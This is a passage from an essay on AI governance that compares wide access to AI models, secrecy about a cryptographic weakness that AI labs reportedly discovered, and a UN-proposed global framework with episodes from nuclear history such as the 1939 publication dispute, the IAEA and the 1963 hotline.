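Waltz also thought that wider possession could make the world safer, but he was writing about a dozen or so governments, which could be deterred because each had a capital city to lose. Nobody can deter an anonymous user that way. Wide access therefore depends more on defence than Waltz's argument did, and defences vary greatly by field. Engineers can repair a software flaw in days and send out the repair over the internet, but a new vaccine takes months at best. The case for wide access is strong where defenders can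 use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. It is weakest for pathogens, because a single successful attack could kill millions. Slow change, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would offer little protection against such an attack.

### Keeping a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings.

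Physicists tried something similar before the war. In 1939 Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Such secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. In the current case, two companies had already made the same discovery independently, and they warn that American laboratories are not the only ones.

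The secrecy still seems justified because it gives defenders time to switch to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Those standards already exist, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. By contrast, a physicist who kept quiet in 1939 had no defence against the bomb to offer anyone.

But outsiders cannot judge how soon a rival or a criminal group might find the weaknesses, because the companies have withheld the dates that would show how long the second company took to follow the first. Groves's secrecy caused a similar but larger problem, since nobody corrected his forecast of a long American monopoly while he kept his reasons secret. The companies could share the dates with independent experts without publishing them, but for now two firms and one government decide what the rest of the world may know about a flaw in systems that everyone uses.

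### A framework within a year

At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. He wants common safety measures and testing methods, more openness about serious incidents, and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

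Guterres did not say who should be allowed to develop the strongest systems. His proposal is closest to the IAEA without the NPT, since it includes inspectors and standards but forbids nothing. This makes it easier to accept, and governments could support it whether they favour a halt, development by a select group or wide access. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for it.

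A plan can be written within a year. The United Nations commission on atomic energy did so in 1946, but adopted its plan without the vote of the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered. Guterres says that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. So far the United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomes in his November essay. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline, in 1963, and had the Non-Proliferation Treaty ready for signature five years later.
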